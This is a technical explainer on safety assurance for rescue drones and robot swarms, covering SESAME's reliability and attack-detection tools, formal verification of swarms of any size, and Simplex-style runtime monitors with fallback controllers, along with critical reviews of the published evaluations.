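The attack detector needs more preparation. In *SESAME*, Papoutsakis, Hatzivasilis and colleagues (2025) first list the system's components and search public databases for known vulnerabilities in them. They then match the vulnerabilities to known attack patterns and arrange the patterns in attack trees, which resemble fault trees with the attacker's goal at the top. While the system is running, a program compares network traffic with rules that describe malicious activity. Each alert corresponds to a step in a tree, and a script follows the steps upward to check whether the attacker can reach the goal.

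A detector of this kind can only recognise attacks for which someone has written a rule. The published evaluation is also limited, because Papoutsakis and colleagues kept the vulnerabilities they found in the project's own robots secret for security reasons. They discuss 11 publicly known vulnerabilities in the Robot Operating System instead.

### From one drone's verdict to a mission plan

Conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) combine the estimates into one of five verdicts for each drone:

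1. Continue, and take over extra tasks if necessary.
2. Continue with its own tasks.
3. Hold position until the problem passes.
4. Return to base or land.
5. Make an emergency landing, which is the default if no other verdict applies.

The verdict depends on the drone's reliability, which SafeDrones grades as high, medium or low, and on how accurately the drone can navigate. The best navigation level requires an error below 0.5 metres. If satellite positioning fails or the attack detector raises an alarm, the drone can navigate with help from neighbouring drones (error below 0.75 metres) or with its own camera (error below 1 metre). The camera option also requires a healthy camera and a good result from SafeML.

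Holding position and landing are not safe everywhere. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which tests a safety monitor on a nuclear inspection robot, points out that a robot may stop in a hazardous place. A drone can follow its certificate and still endanger someone by hovering above a fire or landing on a road full of ambulances.

Mission-level software collects the three drones' verdicts and decides whether the team can finish as planned, has to redistribute tasks, or cannot finish everything. Suppose each drone is searching one strip of land and the third drone has to return to base. If the first drone's verdict is "continue, and take over extra tasks", it can search the rest of the third drone's strip. If the first two drones can only manage their own strips, part of the third strip remains unsearched, and the operator knows which part.

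Three drones with five possible verdicts each make 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, or 35 if it doesn't matter which drone has which verdict, so engineers can check them all before the first flight. Nikolaou and colleagues used DJI Matrice 300 drones on a single control platform, so the team was dynamic, but its size was fixed and all its members were known. The researchers did not test whether a drone from a neighbouring fire brigade could join halfway through a search, which would require its certificate to use the same terms. They also report no test in which one drone took over another's tasks.

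### A fault tree that changes during the flight

Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues (2022) built the reliability model in *SafeDrones* around a fault tree. Their full tree for a generic drone has 9 categories of failure and 28 basic events, but they explain the method using a small tree whose three basic events are failures of the battery, the processor and the propulsion system.

In an ordinary fault tree, each basic event has a probability that engineers fix in advance. In the drones' fault trees, a basic event can contain a model, which is updated by live readings from the drone, called symptoms. The battery event contains a Markov model, which is a set of states and the rates at which the system moves between them. The states include four bands of charge, each 25 percentage points wide. Every second, the software reads the charge, starts the model in the matching band and recalculates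 the probability of failure.

Because battery charge is grouped into bands, a fall from 76% to 74% crosses a boundary and abruptly raises the estimated probability of failure, but a fall from 74% to 51% stays within one band and causes no such jump. According to SafeDrones' *Battery, processor, GPS, and collision models*, the current software treats a battery at or below 25% as having already failed.

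The propulsion model accounts for which motors have stopped. As SafeDrones' *Propulsion-system reliability* explains, two six-rotor drones with five working motors each can be in different states because the position of the dead motor affects whether the drone stays controllable.

For the processor, Aslansefat and colleagues use the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat speeds up ageing:

AF = exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/Tᵣ − 1/Tₐ)]

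MTTF = MTTFᵣ / AF

- AF is the acceleration factor, which is how many times faster the processor ages than at the reference temperature.
- Eₐ is the activation energy, 0.3 electronvolts.
- k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 electronvolts per kelvin. (The paper's table of inputs swaps the labels of Eₐ and k.)
- Tᵣ is the reference temperature, 29°C or 302.15 kelvin.
- Tₐ is the actual temperature, in kelvin.
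- MTTF is the mean time to failure, and MTTFᵣ is its value at the reference temperature, 1,000 hours.

Suppose the processor heats up to 60°C, or 333.15 kelvin:

AF = exp[3,481 × (0.003310 − 0.003002)] ≈ 2.9

MTTF ≈ 1,000 / 2.9 ≈ 342 hours

At 80°C, the mean time to failure would be about 189 hours.

The tree then combines the three results. If any one of the failures is enough to bring the drone down, and they are independent, then:

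P(drone fails) = 1 − (1 − P_battery) × (1 − P_processor) × (1 − P_propulsion)

With illustrative probabilities of 30%, 1% and 2%, the drone's probability of failure is about 32%, nearly all of it due to the battery.

These calculations depend on accurate readings. Aslansefat and colleagues assume perfect monitoring, and according to the SafeDrones documentation, the models don't replace sensors or fault diagnosis. If a faulty gauge reports 80% charge when the battery is at 40%, the estimated risk of failure will be too low.

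### Flying on with a failing battery

In the main test, one drone's battery overheats and its charge drops from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds. Without the SESAME tools, the drone returns to base as soon as the charge drops, and replacing the battery takes an estimated 60 seconds. With the tools, it continues until its estimated probability of failure reaches 0.9 at about 510 seconds, just as it finishes its search.

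Nikolaou and colleagues report an availability of about 91% with the tools and 80% without them. They call this an 11% improvement in mission completion time, although availability and completion time are different quantities, and they don't show the calculation. A 60-second interruption to 510 seconds of flying would leave an availability of 89%, so the 80% presumably includes the trips to and from base. It is less clear why the drone that kept flying scored 91% rather than 100%.

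The bigger problem is that the test compares SafeDrones with a baseline drone that goes home at the first sign of trouble, so almost any drone that stays longer will get more done. A drone that had no monitoring and ignored its battery would also have finished at 510 seconds. To show that SafeDrones makes flights safer, the researchers would need cases in which it lands drones that would otherwise have crashed, and lets others finish.

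The closest comparison is an earlier test by Aslansefat and colleagues, which used the same drop in battery charge and also made the processor overheat 400 seconds into a planned 750-second mission. The estimated risk of failure passed 0.9 at 500 seconds, which called for an emergency landing with a third of the mission left. But they simulated both faults, so nobody knows whether or when the drone would have failed.

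If the threshold of 0.9 is a probability of failure, as it appears to be, nine out of ten drones flown this way would have failed by the time the software triggered a landing. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) gives a scale on which any probability of at least 1 in 1,000 counts as "frequent", the worst category, and the drone's threshold is 900 times that minimum.

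The 0.9 threshold may not correspond to an actual probability of failure. Aslansefat and colleagues give the mission's length as 750 seconds in one place and about 800 hours in another, and they list failure rates for the motors and battery without units. At a constant failure rate, a processor with a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours has a 1 in 4,800 chance of failing within 750 seconds and a 55% chance within 800 hours. Until somebody compares the estimates with real failures, it is safer to treat 0.9 as an adjustable setting. The researchers leave the choice of threshold to safety experts.

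The test also does not account for the other two drones. Suppose all three had 260 seconds of work left when the battery failed, and the two healthy drones split the third one's share. They would finish after about 250 + 260 + 130 = 640 seconds, plus some travel. Flying on with the bad battery would save a little over two minutes, at the risk of losing the drone and hurting someone underneath it. A rescue commander might accept that risk over an empty hillside if people were trapped in the snow, but probably not over a crowd.

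### What 99.8% accuracy leaves out

The second test concerns the search itself. At a higher altitude, the combined uncertainty from SafeML, DeepKnowledge and SINADRA exceeded a 90% threshold, so the drone descended. The uncertainty fell to about 75%, and Nikolaou and colleagues report that person-detection accuracy rose to 99.8%.

They don't give the accuracy before the descent, so the size of the improvement is unknown. People look bigger from lower down, so a drone that always flew at the lower altitude would presumably have detected them just as well. The tools could help a drone choose well when to descend, which matters because it covers less ground per image when it flies low. Measuring that benefit would require comparing search time and the number of people missed across many flights.

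Accuracy can also be a poor measure for a search. If only two of 1,000 images show a person, a detector that never finds anyone is right 99.8% of the time. Nikolaou and colleagues don't report how many images they used, how many people were in them or how many the drone missed. If the detector can be 99.8% accurate when its uncertainty is 75%, the uncertainty score is not the probability of a mistake. It may be useful for ranking images by how unfamiliar they are, but engineers can't enter it directly into a fault tree.

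### Landing with help from a neighbour's camera

In the third test, an attacker sent false messages through the Robot Operating System, and the affected drone strayed from its planned route. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the attack detector registered this immediately, and the drone's certificate switched it to collaborative localisation.

A nearby drone finds the affected one in its camera image and estimates the distance between them. Software uses that distance and the direction to calculate the affected drone's position and guide it down. The affected drone landed safely without any satellite signal.

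This is the most interesting of the three results, because a neighbour supplied a capability that the drone had lost. But it is a single demonstration, and Nikolaou and colleagues give no detection rate, number of false alarms or landing error in metres. The rescue also depends on the helper working properly. If someone jammed satellite signals across the whole area, the helper might not know its own position, and if the attacker could also forge the helper's messages, the guidance could be false.

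It is hard to tell how much of this happened in real flights. Nikolaou and colleagues used real drones and two simulators, DJI Assistant 2 and Gazebo. They say they present results from both the drones and the simulators, but they don't label which results came from which. They describe the search-and-rescue case as one that simulates events. The battery fault repeats the one that Aslansefat and colleagues simulated, and the 510-second finish time was an assumption.

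### Managing risk to get more done

The demonstration belongs to a line of research called dynamic risk management. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a vision for safety-aware machines. Like the trucks that measure their speeds, these machines would assess their actual condition and surroundings instead of assuming the worst case.

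The approach has three parts. Capability assessment determines what the system can still do safely, for example using ConSerts. Risk assessment, which includes SINADRA, determines how dangerous the current situation is. Risk control then chooses an action. A drone needs both assessments because a weak battery is a minor problem above a landing pad but a serious one above a motorway.

Schneider and colleagues say their main goal is better performance, which explains why the battery test reports availability. But better performance is only worth having if the risk stays acceptable, and the test doesn't measure risk. They also concede that the more sophisticated risk models, which may use AI, might not meet the strict integrity levels that safety functions need, so they would keep a simple, conventionally engineered safeguard underneath. On a drone, this might be a fixed rule that forces a landing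 when the battery falls to a certain charge, whatever the models estimate.

*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) finds that decision-making in self-adaptive systems has largely ignored estimated risk so far. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses evidence from operation to raise or lower confidence in individual claims of a safety case. For the drones, one such claim might be that the detector works in snow.

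### Work since the demonstration

Researchers at the University of Hull, a SESAME partner, have since connected SafeML to a Bayesian network in a simulated vehicle platoon. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on traffic signs that the software misreads. In one case, a vehicle driving at 40 km/h reads a 30 km/h sign as 60. Without SafeML, the network's most probable outcome for a vehicle under the limit it has read is "fully safe", at 42%. With SafeML's warning, the most probable outcome is a critical perception failure, at 54%, and the vehicle switches to a more cautious mode.

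The paper prints ten cases with SafeML, which raised the alarm in eight. In two of those eight, the software had read the sign correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider such false alarms harmless because the vehicle only becomes more cautious. That may be true if they are rare, but a rescue drone that keeps descending for no reason covers less ground, and its operator may start to ignore the warnings. SafeML also missed some bad readings. Part of the difficulty is deciding how large a difference should trigger an alarm, which *Q-SafeML* (2025) still lists as a challenge.

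In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) independently tested this kind of monitoring. They didn't test SafeML itself, but some of the methods they tested use the same kinds of statistical distance. They trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and then tested them on photographs from other collections. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%, so detecting the change would have been valuable.

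Methods that compare a window of images with the training data generally worked better as the window grew from 16 to 64 images, but larger windows take longer to fill. A drone that analyses two images a second needs 32 seconds to collect 64, and at 10 metres per second it flies 320 metres in that time. Methods that judge one image at a time mostly took less than a millisecond per image on a data-centre graphics processor, but they were much less reliable. When set to a 95% true-positive rate, they had false-positive rates of 83 to 88%.

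Others have worked on the decision that follows a warning. *MOAR Planner* (2026) adjusts an inspection drone's route using four risk scores between 0 and 1, for wind (W), communication (C), localisation (L) and battery (B). Before a final rescaling, it multiplies the weight it gives to safe navigation by

1 + W/2 + C/4 + L/4 − B

and the weight it gives to speed by

1 − W/2 − C/4 − L/4 + B

If the wind score is 0.6 and the others are 0, the factors are 1.3 for safety and 0.7 for speed, so the drone takes a more careful route. If only the battery score is 0.6, the factors are 0.4 and 1.6, so the drone hurries. A single probability of failure, like the one from SafeDrones, can't show which response a drone needs.

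Many risk models require the probability of an accident after each kind of fault, but these figures are scarce for drones. *PRREACH* (Fronda, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates where a drone could end up, given how it flies, and combines this with maps of what is on the ground. It then changes the drone's controls just enough to keep the risk below an accepted limit. Compared with conventional controllers, it reduced risk by up to 24% when applied before the flight and up to 53% when applied during it. The SESAME battery test has no comparable figure.

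SafeDrones leaves decision thresholds and safety policy to whoever builds the software into a drone, and someone also has to approve those thresholds. European rules help with approving an operation but, according to *Regulatory Frameworks and Development Standards for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), don't prescribe how engineers should develop and verify the aircraft system. A manufacturer that wanted drones to keep flying until their estimated risk of failure reached 0.9, or 0.001, would have to work out for itself how to prove the estimate correct.

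## Proofs that hold for a robot swarm of any size

Engineers can check all 125 combinations of verdicts for three rescue drones before the first flight, but they cannot check every combination for a swarm, a large group of simple robots with no central controller, if they don't know how many robots will be working at any moment. A rescue service might fly three drones this year and thirty next year, and lose four of them on the first day, so its engineers need a proof that holds for any number of drones. For some swarms, a computer can produce such a proof in seconds, provided every robot runs a known program.

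### Checking one swarm size at a time

Model checking, which Güdemann and colleagues used on the factory cell, also works for swarms. Engineers describe each robot as a set of states and the moves between them, and write the requirement in a logical language. The model checker follows every possible move from the initial state, then from each new state it reaches, until it finds no new states. If a run breaks the requirement, the checker can print the moves that led to the failure. Otherwise the requirement holds in every possible run of the model, including runs that nobody would have thought to test.

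In this example, a narrow corridor between two buildings has room for one drone at a time. Each drone is outside, waiting or inside, so n drones have up to 3ⁿ combined states. The times below assume checking a million states per second.

| Drones | Combined states | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | under a millisecond |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
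| 30 | about 206 trillion | 6.5 years |

The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) identifies this growth as an obstacle to checking swarms by conventional means. In one experiment from *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), the checker could not even finish building its model of 90 robots within an hour.

The other problem is that proving a requirement for n robots doesn't prove it for n + 1, and a faster computer would not help with this. Suppose drones share a platform with four landing pads, and each lands on any free pad. The requirement "a landing drone always finds a free pad" holds for up to four drones but fails for five, so an engineer who stopped at four would miss the fault.

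Parameterised verification treats the number of robots as an unknown. Engineers write one template for a robot and one for its surroundings. S(n) is the system of n copies of the robot in those surroundings, φ is the requirement, and the task is to establish whether

S(n) ⊨ φ for every n ≥ 1

where ⊨ means "satisfies". This is an infinite number of model-checking problems, so the proof has to reduce them to a finite number.

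### Counting drones instead of naming them

Counter abstraction is one way to do this. Identical drones are interchangeable, so the checker can record only how many are in each state. For 30 drones at the corridor, this leaves 496 swarm states instead of 206 trillion.

The number of states still grows with the swarm, so the checker stops counting at two and records each count as 0, 1 or 2+ (at least two). Three counts with three values each make 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 abstract states, however many drones the swarm has.

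The engineers then rewrite the drones' moves as changes to the counts:

| Move | When a drone can make it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | It is outside | Outside −1, waiting +1 |
| Enter | It is waiting and the corridor is empty | Waiting −1, inside +1 |
| Leave | It is inside | Inside −1, outside +1 |

Adding a drone turns 0 into 1, turns 1 into 2+, and leaves 2+ unchanged. Removing one turns 1 into 0. Removing one from 2+ may leave either 1 or 2+, because 2+ could mean exactly two drones or more, so the checker has to explore both cases.

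Finally, the checker explores the abstract states, starting with every drone outside. Of the 27 states, one describes an empty swarm and nine have 2+ drones inside, which breaks the rule "at most one inside". If drones enter one at a time, the checker reaches the other 17 and none of the nine. As the table shows, only "enter" adds a drone to the corridor, and a drone can enter only when the corridor is empty, so the inside count can rise from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 2+. The rule therefore holds for every swarm size.

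This proof treats checking the corridor and entering it as a single step. Suppose instead that each drone looks with its camera and flies in half a second later. Two waiting drones can look at the same moment, both see an empty corridor, and both enter. The rule then holds for one drone but fails for any swarm of two or more, because any extra drones can stay outside while the first two collide. To prevent this, engineers need something that lets only one drone claim the corridor at a time, such as a controller with a single permit to hand out.

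*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) addresses requirements that must hold for any number of agents built from known templates, such as the requirement that two agents are never in a restricted area together.

Capping the counts can cause false alarms. Suppose each drone flies through the corridor once and then goes home for good. As long as the drones keep moving, the area outside must eventually empty. But in the abstract model, drones can keep leaving that area forever while its count stays at 2+, as if the supply were infinite. The checker would report a failure that no real swarm could produce. A successful check of an abstraction like this one still proves the requirement for every swarm size.

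### When two drones can stand for all of them

Another technique is to find a cutoff, a swarm size beyond which adding robots doesn't change whether the property being checked holds. Engineers then check every size up to the cutoff with an ordinary model checker, and the result at the cutoff holds for all larger swarms.

The corridor has a cutoff of two under either entry rule. If a larger swarm can put two drones inside at once, we can delete every other drone from the record of that run. Each remaining move is still possible because the corridor is never fuller than it was before, so two drones alone can also end up inside together. Conversely, if two drones alone can do this, two drones in a larger swarm can do it while the others wait outside.

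The argument depends on the entry rule. Suppose that, to prevent long delays, the designers let a waiting drone enter an occupied corridor whenever at least four drones are waiting, itself included. With one to four drones, two are never in the corridor at once. With five, one drone enters, four are left waiting, and another follows it in. Deleting the other three from this run no longer works, because the second drone could enter only while they were waiting. A designer who assumed a cutoff of two would therefore have approved an unsafe rule.

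A proven cutoff can save a lot of work. In the 2013 experiment that timed out at 90 robots, checking a swarm of two took less than 0.1 seconds and was enough to decide whether the requirement held for every swarm size.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Parameterised verification checks whether a system is correct for every value of a parameter n, such as the number of robots in a swarm. The problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can finish with the right answer for every input. According to *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (2026), Apt and Kozen proved the first such result for parameterised verification in 1986, using a single agent whose description depends on n. German and Sistla then found algorithms that work for networks of identical finite-state processes that interact in pairs.

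Small differences between systems can determine whether an algorithm exists that checks a requirement for every swarm size. Even simple requirements are often undecidable when robots have individual identities. The type of requirement also matters. A safety requirement says that something bad never happens, such as two drones being inside together, and a liveness requirement says that something good eventually happens, such as every waiting drone getting through. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (2017) considers robots without memory on a ring of any number of locations. An algorithm can decide whether they avoid forbidden arrangements if they move in synchronised rounds, even if some robots sit out a round. No algorithm can decide whether they can reach a goal arrangement under any of the paper's timing schemes.

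Although particular swarms can still be verified, as the corridor shows, undecidability means that a general tool must sometimes run forever or stop without an answer. Engineers can accept such failures at design time, when they can still simplify the robots and try again.

### A rule that works for two robots and fails for three

The alpha algorithm is meant to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. Each robot counts the neighbours within range and is "connected" if there are enough. A robot that loses its connection turns round and drives back. Once reconnected, it turns left or right at random and carries on.

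In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) checked whether every robot that loses its connection will always regain it. More exactly, they required each robot to know that it will be connected infinitely often, where "know" means that this is true in every situation the robot cannot tell apart from its own. Others had already found that the requirement could fail with three robots, but a larger swarm might still have met it, as swarm designers often hope.

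Their method combines the two techniques:

1. Track exactly as many robots as the requirement mentions, here one. The robots are identical, so this one can stand for any of them.
2. For all the others, record only which states are occupied. When one of them moves, allow for both possibilities, that it was the last robot in its old state and that it wasn't.
3. Check this abstract model. If the requirement holds, it holds for every larger swarm.
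4. If it fails, look for a cutoff c, by testing whether c real robots can reproduce what the abstract model can do with c − 1 tracked robots. Then check each size up to c.

The last step may never end, because some systems have no cutoff. For the alpha algorithm, the abstract check failed, and the tool found a cutoff of three after about nine minutes.

| Robots | Always connected again? | Checking time |
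|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1 second |
| 2 | Yes | not given |
| 3 (the cutoff) | No | 15 seconds |
| 5 | No | 197 seconds |
| 7 | No, by the cutoff | direct check timed out |

A swarm of one robot fails because the robot has no neighbours. A swarm of three can fail too. All three robots start on the same square, and suppose two drive east and one drives west. After one move, the lone robot is two squares from the pair, which is out of range. It turns round and follows them, but all three move at the same speed, so the gap never closes. The pair never turns back, because each still has the other as a neighbour. In a larger swarm, the extra robots can join the pair, and the lone robot is still lost.

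The proof shows that this can happen but not how often. It also assumes that the robots move in step on a 5 × 5 grid and that a robot that drives off one edge reappears at the opposite one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio left out collision avoidance, which their method could not handle. A real robot that swerved round an obstacle or ran slightly faster than the others might find its way back. The result is still useful to a designer because it shows that adding robots doesn't repair the rule.

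### The odds for any number of robots

Many swarm robots make random choices, so a probability may be more useful than a yes-or-no answer. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) extends counter abstraction to such robots. The general problem is again undecidable, and the paper's procedure is partial. If the procedure confirms a limit on a probability, the limit holds for every swarm size, but if it doesn't, the limit may or may not hold.

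The test case was a swarm of foraging robots that rest in a nest, search for food and carry it home. A resting robot starts searching with probability 0.5. At each step away from the nest, a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3, and it gives up after three steps without success. The requirement set an upper limit on the chance that the swarm brings home two units of food in time, even if the robots act in the most favourable order.

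| Steps allowed | Lowest limit confirmed among those tested |
|---|---|
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 12 | 95% |
| 14 | 99% |

A million robots would have no more than a 50% chance of collecting two units in six steps because a step in this model is usually one action by one robot, so the whole swarm gets only six actions. On a real field, a million robots would act at once, so the limit is correct but of little use for estimating how long the swarm would take. It is also an upper limit on the chance of success, while someone relying on the swarm would usually want to know the minimum chance.

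Upper limits are more useful when the event is a failure. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano's longer version of the work, also covers systems with several kinds of robot. One example has any number of transmitters and any number of jammers on four radio channels. A transmission gets through with probability 0.8 on a clear channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. The chance of failing to deliver six messages is at most 19.35% in 25 rounds and at most 0.26% in 45 rounds.

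A reader can check the first figure by hand. In the worst case, the jammers block all four channels in every round and only one transmission is attempted, so delivery fails if 25 tries at 30% each give no more than five successes:

P(failure) = Σ C(25, i) × 0.3ⁱ × 0.7²⁵⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to 5, ≈ 0.1935

Here C(25, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 25 tries succeed. Once every channel is blocked, more jammers cannot make things worse, so one limit can cover any number of jammers.

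In another of their cases, a larger swarm is more likely to fail. Robots drive along a track and try to stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a position sensor that can be wrong by up to two units either way, with all five readings equally likely. A robot stops when its sensor reads at least 20, and then signals robots without sensors to stop too. At position 18, one reading in five is 20, so a robot may stop everyone too early. If n robots each take one reading there, the probability that at least one gives a false signal is

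P(false signal) = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

which is 20% for one robot and 79% for seven. For unlimited numbers, the abstract model gives a limit of 100%. That is true but useless, and the designers would do better to require two or three robots to agree before anyone signals.

With counter abstraction, the amount of computation depends on the complexity of each robot rather than the number of robots. In the 2019 foraging tests with a three-step search, building the model took 1.2 seconds if food was at most one step away and 140 seconds if it could be four steps away. At five steps, the program exceeded its 150-second limit. Lomuscio and Pirovano warn that the abstract model can grow exponentially with the number of states per robot, so a realistic drone with a battery, a camera and a flight plan could easily be too complex to verify this way.

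### Robots that join and leave

All these proofs allow any number of robots but assume that the number stays fixed during a run. At a disaster site, however, drones arrive late, crash and leave to recharge. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) covers systems that agents can join or leave at any moment, and proves that the general verification problem is undecidable for these systems too.

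They found an algorithm for one class of open systems, which they call collective. In a collective system, a robot's next state may depend on which actions other robots are performing, but not on which robots are performing them or how many. A system in which a robot stops when any other robot signals is collective. The corridor system isn't, because admitting one drone at a time requires that drone to claim the corridor individually. They offer a partial procedure for a second class, which allows such claims.

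In both methods, the engineers add two states to the robot template, "not yet joined" and "left for good". This turns a system whose membership changes into one with a fixed but arbitrary number of robots, some of which haven't arrived or have already gone. It works as long as only finitely many robots take part in any one run, which is true of any physical swarm. A robot that leaves and returns counts as a new one.

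One of their test cases is close to the corridor. Trains want to use a tunnel, and a controller turns a light red when one enters and green when it leaves. The tool needed only 45 states to check three requirements:

- If the light is green, the tunnel is empty, and if a train is inside, the light is red. This holds.
- Two trains are never in the tunnel together. This holds.
- A red light always turns green again eventually. This fails.

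The third requirement fails because a train may leave the system while it is inside the tunnel. It never reports its exit, so the light stays red forever.

For drones, leaving the system in this way might mean losing radio contact halfway along the corridor. A permanent red light is the right response, because the drone may still be hovering there. An engineer who tried to fix the liveness failure by turning the light green after a minute could cause a collision. The model might not reveal the mistake, because a drone that has left the system no longer counts as inside the corridor. The engineers would need a way to confirm that the corridor is physically empty, such as a camera at each end, and would have to add it to the model.

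### Learned controllers and machine-written proofs

The robots discussed so far follow hand-written rules. A neural network is harder to verify because its inputs and internal values are real numbers rather than a short list of states. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) presents a method that trains controllers together with mathematical functions that certify their behaviour, one for reaching a goal and one for avoiding collisions. A verifier searches for cases where the certificates fail, and training continues with those cases. The paper tests the method on groups of robots and a vehicle platoon.

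*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) presents a way to prove requirements for any number of agents that use neural networks. Each agent uses a network to interpret its situation and a conventional program to limit which actions it may then take. The procedure always gives a correct answer if the requirement covers a fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, the problem is undecidable even for a known number of these agents.

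One test of the method used a guarding game. Each agent starts with three health points and can have at most four. An agent loses two points by guarding and gains one by resting if another agent is guarding. If nobody guards, every agent loses three. A small neural network, with two hidden layers of four neurons, was trained in games with four agents. The test was whether at least two agents could still be alive after a given number of steps. In a colony of two, both agents can survive two steps but not three. In any colony of three or more, including those larger than the four agents used in training, at least two can survive five steps, the longest period tested.

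The proof shows only that some sequence of choices keeps two agents alive. The researchers also checked the stronger requirement that the agents survive whatever happens. That requirement fails after one step, because the volunteers may all choose to rest. A safety engineer would need the stronger kind of result, and for a far larger network.

Theorem provers can also handle unlimited numbers, because they can check proofs that cover every n by induction. *Verification of Unbounded Client-Server Systems with Distinguishable Clients* (2026) contrasts this approach, which requires expert guidance, with its own automatic search. The search can track individual clients, which simple counting can't, but it examines only runs up to a chosen length, which also limits how many clients they can include. AI systems that write proofs could supply much of the expert guidance, and the theorem prover would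 reject any faulty step. People would still need to check that the model describes the real robots, because the theorem prover only checks that the proof is correct for the model.

### Simplified motion and half-broken robots

The corridor model has no distances or speeds. A drone is either inside the corridor or not, and it switches instantly. Real drones need room to stop, and a gust can push a waiting drone through the entrance. Engineers can include continuous motion, but the computation needed rises sharply. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports runs with simulated physics in which the program verified one or two robots in almost no time. With three robots, it explored roughly 10,000 to 14,000 possibilities in each of nine settings and reached the 60-second limit in all of them without an answer.

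Engineers can prove the entry rule for any number of drones in the simple model, and show separately that one drone with a permit stays clear of another that is waiting. The second proof involves only two drones, so it can use realistic physics. But the assumptions of the two proofs have to match. If a drone's tail is still in the corridor when the software reports that it has left, the drones can collide even though both proofs are correct.

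The proofs also assume that every robot follows its template, and a damaged robot may not. The 2018 survey of robot verification cites research by Winfield and Nembrini, who found that a partly failed robot caused a swarm more trouble than a completely dead one. This is probably because other robots ignore a dead neighbour but keep responding to one that can't move if its radio still works. Engineers can add the faults they anticipate to the template as extra states, but this makes the model larger.

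### A thousand copies and one stranger

Adding a thousand identical drones to the corridor leaves the abstract model unchanged at 27 states. The new drones can only do what the template allows, so the proof already covers them.

Analysing a system with any number of processes is sometimes easier than analysing one process. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (Roupin, 2026) studies identical processes that raise and lower shared counters, all starting at zero. The question is whether any process can ever reach a given state. If the processes cannot test whether a counter is zero, a computer can answer this for every number of processes in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the program. For exactly one process, the same question is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows exponentially in the worst case. The unlimited case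 is easier because whenever one process needs a higher counter, enough others can be added to raise it, so the checker doesn't have to track how much is left in each counter.

Roupin points out that this advantage disappears if a counter may start at one, because the first process to lower it becomes distinguishable from the others. The single permit for the corridor is such a counter. This doesn't matter in a system as small as the corridor, but in a larger one, a rule that singles out one member can make the analysis much harder.

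A proof can also cover several known types of drone. If each type has its own three counts, two types give 27 × 27 = 729 abstract states, and ten types give about 206 trillion. Adding types therefore brings back the rapid growth in the number of states that counting removed.

A single drone with unknown software may not wait for a permit, and then the rule can fail with just two drones in the air. The engineers have no list of its states or moves, so they have nothing to count. If they assume it may do anything, the checker will immediately find a run in which it enters an occupied corridor.

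Engineers can make progress with an unfamiliar drone if it comes with a guarantee, like those in a conditional safety certificate. Suppose its maker guarantees only that it never enters without a permit and always returns the permit after leaving. The engineers can write a template that allows every behaviour consistent with that guarantee, and repeat the proof. They don't need to know how the drone navigates or what it is carrying. The result covers any number of drones from any maker that gives the same guarantee, but someone still has to establish that each maker's software satisfies it.

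## Drones running unverified software behind a monitor and a safe fallback

If a neural network flies a drone, the drone's maker may be unable to prove that it will meet a requirement, such as never entering a corridor without a permit. The Simplex design lets the maker leave the network unverified and instead verify two simpler programs, a monitor and a fallback controller. The network flies the drone most of the time. The monitor checks the drone's state many times a second and, when the drone gets too close to danger, hands control to the fallback controller, which does something simple, such as braking to a hover.

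*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the design's name to a 1998 paper on control systems. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car with dual controls, where the learner can drive badly as long as the instructor can always take over in time.

### The last moment to brake

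Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s towards a boundary that it must not cross. The fallback brakes at 4 m/s², and 0.2 seconds pass before the braking starts. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, use the same kind of sum for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing:

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

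distance = 10 × 0.2 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 2 + 12.5 = **14.5 m**

The monitor must switch to the fallback at least 14.5 m before the boundary. If it switches at 14 m, the drone crosses the boundary at 2 m/s, even if the fallback works perfectly.

The reaction time depends on how often the monitor runs. With ten checks a second, the drone may be just over 14.5 m from the boundary at one check and 13.5 m from it at the next. Another 0.1 seconds may pass before the fallback sends its first command, which leaves 12.5 m, exactly the braking distance. With one check a second and the same fallback delay, the monitor would have to switch to the fallback 23.5 m before the boundary.

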